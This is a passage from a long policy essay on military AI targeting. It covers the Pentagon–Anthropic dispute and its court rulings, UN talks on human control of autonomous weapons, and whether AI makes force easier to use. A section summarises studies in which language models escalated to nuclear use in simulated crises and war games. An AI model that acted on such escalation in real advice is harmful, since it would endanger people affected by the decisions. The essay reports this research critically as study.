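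The memorandum also ordered a separate policy, due by the same deadline, on how agencies govern AI in national security systems. Under US law, these include systems for commanding military forces, so the policy could apply to Maven even if the directive doesn't.

The memorandum's policy might still miss outdated records. It calls for AI that is reliable, which it defines as able "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". A program that accurately displays a ten-year-old target record would meet that definition. To catch the error at Minab, the policy would also need a requirement about the age of the evidence.

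### How the dispute with Anthropic began

The memorandum also limits companies' power over military AI. A dispute with Anthropic, whose language model Claude was part of Maven, had made the issue urgent.

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed work such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the military used the model. While the limits were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to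 $200 million.

That autumn the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic was concerned that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

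Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the Pentagon would be calling Anthropic a danger to national security while also treating it as essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

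On 27 February, the day before the Iran campaign began, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March under two laws. One, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems because an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The other is section 4713 of title 41, according to the court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic challenged the title 10 designation before a federal judge in California and the title 41 designation in the federal appeals court in Washington.

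### Two courts, two results

Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, but on 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the appeals judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war.

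In the final California ruling, on 27 August, Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair process. She also found that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk, and that the law did not allow Hegseth to bar contractors from doing any business with the company.

The government's only written justification was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and the government did not rebut that evidence. Two days after the date on the memo, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote,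 "I think we are very close here." Lin took this as a sign that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage, but she stressed that it was free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court upheld the other designation by two to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At the hearing in May, Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box", and Katsas had worried that it might not work as the government wanted (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

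This is a better argument for the government than Michael's, because a language model can behave unpredictably even if its maker has no secret access to it. However, the argument applies to every company's models. In California the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors, which left only its distrust of Anthropic. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, read the law more narrowly. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, she thought the law concerned suppliers who might sabotage a product or steal data, and that Congress had in mind hostile states, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

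Because the designations rest on different laws, the appeals ruling did not automatically overturn Lin's. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast. A win might come too late to restore much of Anthropic's military business. Constantin reports that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers by September.

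### May a supplier limit lawful military use?

The government's best argument is that elected officials, Congress and the courts should decide what the armed forces may do, and that a commander must be able to rely on a tool in a crisis. Michael told the California court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions. If that is accurate, a commander under attack might have to wait for a company executive's approval. A staff using software from five companies might have to follow five sets of private rules on top of the law. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues that Lin gave too little weight to this kind of uncertainty.

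The June memorandum addresses part of this concern by requiring agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system US forces depend on unless the government approves. This requirement is easier to defend than the demand that companies allow all lawful uses. A company can promise never to switch off its model during a war and still refuse, before signing the contract, to supply it for certain purposes.

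Anthropic's best argument is that the maker of a product knows where it is likely to fail. A company that has not found its model safe for choosing whom to kill has good reason not to sell it for that purpose. The restrictions were narrow, the Pentagon knew about them in advance, and it could buy from other companies. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation, but before the designations Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

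A promise to use AI lawfully does not rule out autonomous weapons either, because US policy permits them after a review that can be waived. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, accepting Anthropic's restrictions might have made little difference to the military. But Parnell's description is narrower than the directive's definition, which also covers weapons that select their own targets while a person watches and can stop them. The Pentagon and Anthropic could both sincerely oppose "autonomous weapons" and still disagree about whether a particular drone is one. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues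 that the Pentagon should update its definitions because people can't agree on what the term means.

The government's argument is a good reason to buy AI from someone else, but a much weaker reason to stop defense contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the military. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But one company's refusal offers the public little protection if its competitors agree to the same work. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns.

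The dispute has little to do with what went wrong at Minab. Anthropic's two restrictions were already in its usage policy for the military before the strike, and neither covered software that summarizes intelligence or ranks targets for people to approve. They would not have required anyone to recheck an old record. The Pentagon's preferred wording, "all lawful uses", would have required it only where the law of war already did. A contract could require software to show the age of the evidence behind every target, but the negotiations the court describes were about autonomous warfare and surveillance.

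### Congress and the question of human approval

More than 120 Democrats in Congress signed a letter about AI in targeting. Oliverio reported that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September doubted that human approval was enough. Letters and hearings can draw attention to a problem, but they don't require targeting officers to change what they do.

A law could, but one that only required a human decision before each strike would not have protected the school, because people already made that decision. It would matter more for autonomous weapons, which can attack without anyone approving the particular target.

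To prevent another Minab, Congress would have to specify what the person must check. It could, for example, require by law that target records have expiry dates and that the Pentagon report how often commanders used the emergency exception. Classified reports to the armed services committees would let lawmakers see whether the exception had become routine without making the targets public.

Even a precise rule needs people to carry it out. Hegseth cut the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence even though Congress had required it. A duty to recheck records would also need money for analysts.

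## The proposal for meaningful human control in international law

Many governments want a treaty on autonomous weapons that would require more than the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the US directive. Campaigners usually call for meaningful human control, which is control by people with the information, time, understanding and authority to decide on an attack and answer for it. After 13 years of discussion at the UN, governments have agreed on a working definition of these weapons and a list of safeguards, but not on a treaty.

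### From a campaign group to the UN

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013. The group is named after the article of Additional Protocol I that requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. British ministers had promised that weapons would always be under human control, and the group wanted to know what that control had to include. It later explained that hardly anyone accepts a weapon that uses force with no human control, and that a person who presses a button whenever a computer gives the signal, without knowing what is happening, isn't in control either.

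That description fits a careless user of decision-support software as well as the operator of an autonomous weapon, but the main UN talks have dealt only with autonomous weapons. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary and blinding laser weapons. Its members met informally from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a group of government experts, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes. In 2023 the experts agreed that states should limit the types of targets autonomous weapons can attack and the duration and scope of their operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*.

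Later that year the convention's members told the group to draw up "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This meant the experts would draft the possible contents of a treaty without deciding whether there would be one.

### What control consists of

In 2016, the NGO Article 36 proposed four elements of meaningful human control: predictable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, human judgment in time to make a difference, and accountability. Others have since added detail to them.

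An officer deciding whether to strike the harbour warehouse from the earlier example needs reliable, current information about what the building holds. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) also treats a working understanding of the system as essential, so the officer should know if the software tends to mistake refrigeration units for missile canisters. The officer needs time to follow up a doubt, and the power to refuse the strike without first proving that the building is civilian. Somebody must also be accountable for the result.

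An autonomous weapon also needs limits on where and for how long it can operate. An officer may know that no buses will use a stretch of road for the next ten minutes, but nobody can know that about a whole province for a week.

One condition can't make up for the lack of another. For example, time, training and the authority to refuse won't help an officer whose only evidence is out of date.

### Tracking and tracing

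The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the idea a theoretical basis in their 2018 article *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, under which people control what they do if they act through a decision process that is their own and responds to reasons. For example, a driver who would brake for a child controls the car even when no child runs into the road.

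Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people involved and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They count the people and organisations around a device as part of the system. One way to apply this condition is to ask whether the outcome would change if an important fact changed. At Minab, a naval building had become a school, which is one of the strongest possible reasons against a strike. The targeting process still produced a strike, so it failed to track that reason even though people approved the attack.

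The second condition, tracing, is that what the system does can be traced to at least one of the people who designed or used it. That person must be able to understand the system's capabilities and possible effects, and to see that others may justifiably hold them responsible. The analyst who noticed the school in 2019 did not approve the strike, and the people who approved it apparently did not know about the school. Not knowing isn't always an excuse, however, because the condition depends on what a person was in a position to understand. A commander who bypassed a warning about old intelligence could have found out more.

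On this theory, human approval of each attack is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. An air-defence battery that fires by itself could meet both conditions if its designers matched its criteria closely to the real threat and its commander understood where it might fail. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 did not meet both, because its criteria for identifying a missile were so broad that a friendly aircraft fit them.

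Whoever applies the theory must decide whose reasons are relevant, because a weapon could respond perfectly to the wishes of a commander who wants to destroy a village. Testing is also difficult, since testers can't try out every fact that might change in a war.

### Arguments for and against requiring control

The legal argument starts from the fact that the law of war binds people and states, not machines, so a person has to judge whether each attack is proportionate. If a weapon picks its target six hours after launch, the person who launched it may never have judged the attack that takes place.

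Critics say the proposed standard is too vague to be law. Israel told the expert group in September 2026 that some readers might take "human judgment and control" to mean continuous control over a weapon in operation, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Panama's delegate had argued earlier in the meeting that human control was neither new nor vague after more than ten years of discussion. Human Rights Watch argued in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the content of the rule matters more than the term.

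The law of war already depends on vague words such as "feasible" and "excessive", so vagueness alone is a weak reason to reject a rule requiring meaningful human control. But the phrase is still imprecise after ten years of discussion, and governments that agree on it may disagree about what it requires. Limits on the area, duration and number of attacks are more useful, because an investigator can check whether a force kept to them.

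The moral argument is that a machine should not decide to kill a person, because it can't understand what a life is worth. In August 2026, the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (The Irish Times, 2026). *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, 2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

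One objection is that waiting for a human decision can also kill people. Singapore's delegate pointed out that incoming threats may leave air defences only seconds to respond. Suppose radar detects ten missiles 30 kilometres away, all flying at one kilometre a second. They will arrive in 30 seconds, so an operator who needs ten seconds to approve each shot can approve only three, and the other seven missiles will get through.

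The ICRC answers that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects, which they can do by deciding beforehand where, when and against what it may fire. Direct control over the weapon isn't necessarily required. This largely resolves the case of missile defence, and shooting down a missile kills nobody directly. But a battery can still mistake an aircraft for a missile, which is a reason to keep operators able to intervene when friendly aircraft are nearby.

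Panama argued that human control is needed to establish who is legally responsible if an autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime. Stop Killer Robots argues that real accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

However, human approval did not prevent the mistaken strikes on the Chinese embassy and the school in Minab. Nine months after the Minab strike, the public still doesn't know who was responsible. A related danger is that the person closest to a machine takes the blame for a failure that others built into it, for which the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone".

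Supporters of meaningful control can reply that the people who approved these strikes lacked accurate information, so their control was never meaningful. This is true in both cases, but the reply is too easy if supporters decide only after each disaster that control was missing. They need to define the conditions for meaningful control in advance, for example by setting a maximum age for the evidence behind a target. It would then be possible to test whether strikes that meet those conditions go wrong less often.

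The last argument is about accuracy. A person may notice something that a weapon's designers did not foresee, such as a soldier trying to surrender with a shirt instead of a white flag. But Russia's delegate told a September meeting that autonomous weapons had big advantages and could significantly reduce harm, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. That is possible, since machines don't get tired or frightened, and some already recognise certain objects very well.

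Russia offered no figures at that point, and armed forces have published little that would settle the matter. Even if figures showed that machines made fewer mistakes than people, it might still be better to keep a human reviewer. If a machine chose the wrong target 2 times in 1,000 and people working alone did so 4 times, a reviewer who caught half of the machine's mistakes would cut the rate to 1 in 1,000. To catch those mistakes, the reviewer would need information that the machine lacked.

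### The text that governments agreed in September

The expert group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, spent three years on a draft that diplomats called the rolling text. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It recommended that states do the following:

- keep autonomous weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations
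- limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks
- prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention
- make sure that it can be deactivated in time or can disable itself
- use it only against military objects and within a defined perimeter.

The draft also called for realistic testing, training, screens that operators can understand, and measures against automation bias.

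By September 2026 the main formula no longer contained the word "meaningful", and delegates were arguing over "human". The chair suggested replacing "human judgment and control" with "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed this because it weakened the suggestion of continuous supervision. Portugal worried that the control might then not be human. Britain replied that some controls are technical, and that the legal judgment is what must stay human. Britain's point has some merit, since software that keeps a drone inside a boundary is a control, but such software protects people only if someone has drawn the boundary sensibly.

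The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, with the new word order. To reach consensus, the chair had to cut a paragraph against states making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully. In the United Nations transcript of 3 September, the chair explained that some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken states' existing obligations. Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still considered the result a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

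Participants agreed on the wording but disagreed about its legal force. During the negotiations, the ICRC insisted that all the safeguards were required, even if the details varied from case to case. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations. According to the United Nations transcript of the final day, Türkiye said that the references to control created no legal standard beyond existing law and did not require constant direct control. It also said the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

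### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC supported the draft but wanted two additions, which it set out in August in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

The first is a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to be "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not risk unlawful killings. A weapon would have to tell civilians from fighters and also recognise fighters who are wounded or surrendering, whom the law protects. The ICRC also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of these weapons.

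The second would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become military targets because of their location, current use or intended purpose. The working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily but is carrying ordinary passengers again by the time the weapon strikes. Here too the data is outdated, but the weapon acts on it without anyone reviewing the target.

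Restricting targets in this way would help more with tanks than with buildings, because a tank is unlikely to be converted to civilian use. Lawyers usually count a military headquarters as military by nature, and the school in Minab had reportedly been one. If a weapon had relied on the old record, the rule could therefore have given false reassurance about that building.

The proposal also only partly fits the moral argument, because an autonomous weapon could still attack a tank that no person had chosen and kill its crew. The ICRC can defend the distinction between objects and people on grounds of risk, since a tank is much easier to identify than a fighter in a crowd. Someone who believes that no machine should ever decide to kill would have to want a stricter rule.

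### The decision of 21 November 2026

Support for a treaty grew quickly. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. By September 2026, more than 70 states held that view, according to Automated Decision Research. Before the convention's review conference in November, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations.

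About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). On 21 November the conference agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The decision leaves open whether any new rules will be legally binding. The convention works by consensus among 128 states, so any one of them can block a decision.

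The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The experts now have a deadline and an agreed text to work from, which is more than they had in 2023. But the states that blocked a binding treaty in November can block one again in 2028.

Some observers told Reuters that governments should consider negotiating elsewhere, as governments did for the treaties against anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, and they would probably stay out of one on autonomous weapons too. Such a treaty would bind its members and might put pressure on other states, but it wouldn't have governed the Iran campaign.

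### The United States, Russia and China

The United States and Russia both argue that existing law is enough, according to a March 2026 Reuters report in ThePrint. Russia accepts that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but its delegate said in September that each state should choose the form. A state could then describe almost any arrangement as human control. Before the November conference, the United States proposed a five-year path towards a nonbinding agreement, The Science Diplomat reported.

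The Minab strike gives some support to the view that existing law is enough, because the law already protected the school and required planners to verify the target. A new treaty would not have made the strike any more illegal. But a treaty could be useful if it turned the general duty to verify targets into specific steps that a targeting staff can't easily skip, and this possibility makes the argument that current law is sufficient look weaker.

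In November 2024 US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. In its account of the meeting, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to columnist Catherine Thorbecke. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

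Bessent's version would cover far more than nuclear weapons but would require very little. Humans were involved in the decision to strike the school, and an Israeli officer who spends 20 seconds approving a name is also involved.

### Whether the texts cover decision-support systems

The September report defines an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that causes loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The Maven Smart System doesn't fit this definition when it proposes a building as a target and an officer orders the strike.

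On 4 September, the chair clarified that the definition also excludes a weapon that attacks a specific group of targets the attack's planners have themselves identified, such as one particular formation of tanks. It does cover a weapon they send to find any tanks in an area. The Tomahawks at Minab fall outside this definition, as they do under the US directive.

Legal scholar Aurel Sari raises the possibility in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that software like Maven might still come under the definition when it is connected to an autonomous weapon. Earlier drafts covered only components "functionally integrated" with a weapon, while the final text covers those "operating together" with it. If Maven passed targets straight to a drone that could attack without approval, Maven might count as part of the weapon, and states might have to review its legality.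 The chair maintained that the new wording means the same as the old, but Sari doubts this.

A 2024 draft extended the definition to weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation", which came closer to covering the button-presser Article 36 had described. Article 36 supported the change in its *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) and argued that states should not permit any weapon, or any practice in the use of force, that lacks meaningful human control. Such a practice could include approving a list of names at 20 seconds each. By December 2025, the clause about nominal input was no longer in the draft.

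Several of the remaining safeguards, especially those on training, testing and automation bias, would suit decision-support software well, but the draft applied them only to autonomous weapons. It also had no explicit rule on how old the evidence behind a target may be. The accord governments plan to work out by 2028 is also about autonomous weapons. When staff use Maven to prepare a strike for an officer's approval, the relevant international rule is still the duty to verify the target.

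## Whether AI targeting makes force easier to use

The duty to verify a target applies once a state is using force. The UN Charter governs the earlier decision to start, and forbids force against another state except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. AI could lower the threshold for going to war, so that a government attacks for weaker reasons. It could also lower the threshold for striking a target, so that a force at war attacks a particular building or person on weaker evidence. A state can be slow to go to war but careless about targets once it is fighting, so evidence that AI lowers one threshold does not show that it lowers the other.

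### The expected cost of a war

Critics of these technologies assume that leaders weigh what they hope to gain from a war against the burdens they expect it to bring. Missiles and drones keep a country's own soldiers out of danger. Targeting software lets a smaller staff plan a campaign faster, and a long list of prepared targets lets the campaign begin at full pace. If this reduces the expected burdens, leaders may use force instead of negotiating further, or use it sooner.

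AI contributes mainly to planning and to the supply of targets. The Maven Smart System, for example, doesn't itself take pilots out of danger. Most of the research is about drones and casualties, so it tests only part of the argument that AI targeting makes force easier to use.

Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, explain the logic in terms of bargaining. An invented example shows how it works. Two states dispute something worth 100 to each of them, and both believe the stronger one has a 60% chance of winning all of it in a war. If war would bring each side losses worth 20, the stronger state can expect 60 − 20 = 40 from fighting, so it will accept any deal that gives it at least 40. The weaker state can expect 40 − 20 = 20, so it will give up as much as 80. Both sides therefore prefer any deal that gives the stronger state between 40 and 80 to a war.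 If new technology cuts the stronger state's losses to 5, it will insist on at least 55, and the range of possible deals shrinks to between 55 and 80.

A deal is still possible, so in this simple model a lower cost of war doesn't cause fighting by itself. But it leaves less room for misjudgment. Suppose the stronger state's leaders wrongly think they have a 90% chance of winning. At a cost of 20, they would still settle for 70, which the weaker state would concede. At a cost of 5, they would hold out for 85, and no deal would be possible. A lower cost of war is therefore most dangerous when leaders are also overconfident, and fast, impressive software could both reduce the cost and add to their overconfidence.

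The example also supports the argument that better targeting can prevent wars. If the weaker state expects accurate strikes to inflict losses of 35 instead of 20, it will concede up to 95, and a deal at 85 becomes possible again. This is peace through intimidation, and it works only if the weaker state believes the threat.

Some writers welcome a lower threshold for using force in certain cases. *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2015) cites Zach Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu, who argue that governments would be more willing to intervene for humanitarian reasons if they did not have to risk their own troops. Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun suggest that drones could make large wars less likely and small ones more likely.

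A more sceptical reply is that leaders go to war for political reasons, whether or not they have AI. The United States fought long wars in Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq without anything like today's Maven, and suffered heavy losses. This shows that countries can go to war without AI, but it doesn't rule out that AI could tip a close decision towards war.

### Survey experiments on drones

If the risk to soldiers holds democracies back from using force, voters should be more willing to support an attack by drones. Walsh and Schulzke's 2015 study tested this on more than 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants read about a fictional conflict in which US forces attacked with drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops, chosen at random. The purpose of the attack also varied among fighting terrorists, intervening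 on humanitarian grounds, restraining an aggressive state, and supporting an ally against an armed threat within its borders.

Drones raised support for all four purposes, but only by a modest amount, comparable to the effect of gender. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that this would probably not tip public opinion towards war in most circumstances. The effect could matter when opinion is closely divided. A hypothetical five-point gain would turn 47% support into a majority, but would leave 30% support well short of one.

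Later work cast doubt on even this modest effect. People who read that the United States is sending drones may draw conclusions about the conflict, for instance that it would be unusually dangerous for ground troops. In *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, McDonald and Walsh (2020), the latter of whom also worked on the earlier study, ran three experiments in which they led participants to believe that the weather had determined the choice between drones and ground troops. Support for the attack then did not differ between the two. But voters in a real crisis would also draw conclusions from the choice of weapon, so drones could still affect support indirectly.

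Civilian deaths may matter more to voters than military casualties. Lawfare describes another experiment by Walsh, in which different participants read about a raid that would cause about 25 US military casualties, a drone strike that would probably fail, or a drone strike that would kill civilians. The prospect of civilian deaths reduced support the most. An account in The American Prospect of what appears to be the same experiment cautions that the sample was not random. If the result holds more widely, a promise of precise targeting could win more support for a war than a promise to protect soldiers.

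None of these experiments asked about software that finds targets, which voters may never hear about. They also measured public opinion, not leaders' decisions, and the two can differ. Walsh and Schulzke cite Charles Hyde, who considers the public's aversion to casualties a myth but found strong evidence that policymakers believe in it. Drones could therefore make leaders more willing to fight even if voters don't much care which weapons leaders use.

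### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had the same language model run eight imaginary countries, which interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day the model chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers scored the actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation.

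All five models that Rivera and colleagues tested escalated at first, even in a scenario that began without a conflict. In that scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear actions made up about 0.2% of all actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and about 7% of those by a version of GPT-4 without safety training. GPT-4 and Claude 2 took none. The researchers called the study an illustrative proof of concept, and the models they tested are now several generations old.

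In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its next action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it announced. Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games and never chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender.

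A player reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by randomly replacing some actions with more extreme ones. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the rule turned both into all-out war.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

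The game rewarded escalation, because the player who took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won. GPT-5.2 mostly showed restraint when there was no deadline, and lost all four of those games against the other models. A model that escalated may just have been playing to win, while real leaders also have to think about what would be left of their country afterwards.

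A larger study without such rewards found much less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models, including GPT-5.2, to questions based on 151 scenarios. In half of the scenarios, a nuclear-armed state in a crisis had to decide how far to escalate. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers about these crises, though the models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

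Part of the gap between the two studies arises because a game gives players many chances to use a nuclear weapon. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If each of two players had a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on every turn, at least one would be used in about 48% of games (1 − 0.98³²). That is half the rate in Payne's games, so the rewards, the build-up of tension over a game and the differences between models probably account for much of the rest.

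Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. The researchers asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the crisis questions. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The gap may partly reflect real differences in strategy. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

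In 2024, Max Lamparth and others compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues compared their models with people.

Even if every language model escalated in every simulation, this would be weak evidence that governments using AI to find targets are more likely to use force. In a simulation, the model takes the leader's place and decides whether to fight. Maven helps officers find and rank sites, but the decision to go to war remains with political leaders, who have voters, allies and their own survival to consider. The simulations are more relevant to officials who ask a language model for options during a crisis, because its answers could influence which options they consider.

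### More strikes on weaker evidence

Once a war has begun, a limit on the number of missions gives commanders a practical reason to be selective. Suppose a staff has 200 possible targets, 50 with strong evidence and 150 with weaker evidence, and can carry out 50 strikes a day. Each strike on a target with weaker evidence uses a mission that could have gone to one with strong evidence. If faster planning and more weapons raise the limit to 200 strikes a day, the staff can attack every target, and skipping those with weaker evidence would leave aircraft on the ground, so the standard of evidence can fall without anyone deciding to lower it.

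Pressure from above can also lower the standard for choosing targets, as when Israel's prime minister asked why the army had not struck 5,000 targets in Gaza in the first two days. Software that scores targets makes the standard especially easy to lower, because an officer only has to change the cut-off score.

The US drone campaign in Pakistan shows that standards for choosing targets can loosen considerably without AI. Walsh and Schulzke write in their 2018 book that until 2008 the United States attacked only when it had located a particular militant leader. It carried out two such strikes in 2006 and four in 2007. New rules then allowed attacks on groups of armed men who behaved like militants, even if nobody knew who they were, as long as no civilians were nearby. One American official complained, "They count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are." The number of strikes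 rose to 34 in 2008, 53 in 2009 and 119 in 2010.

The figures can't show whether officials relaxed the rules because they were able to strike more often or because they already wanted more strikes. Officials tightened the rules again in early 2012, and strikes fell to 48 that year, although they had already dropped to 73 in 2011. The United States still had its drones, so the technology did not determine how strict the rules were.

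Better technology can also let commanders require more certainty before a strike. Drone operators are in no danger, so their commanders can order them to hold fire until they are sure who is below. Targeting software could likewise give analysts more time to check each target, but only if commanders don't use all the time it saves to attack more targets.

Armed forces could find out which of these is happening by recording the evidence behind each target. If 90% of the targets on the first day of a campaign had a recent picture and two independent sources, but only 60% did a month later, the standard of evidence would have fallen. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote the 2022 CNA proposals for protecting civilians, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards.

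### The 2026 Iran war as a test

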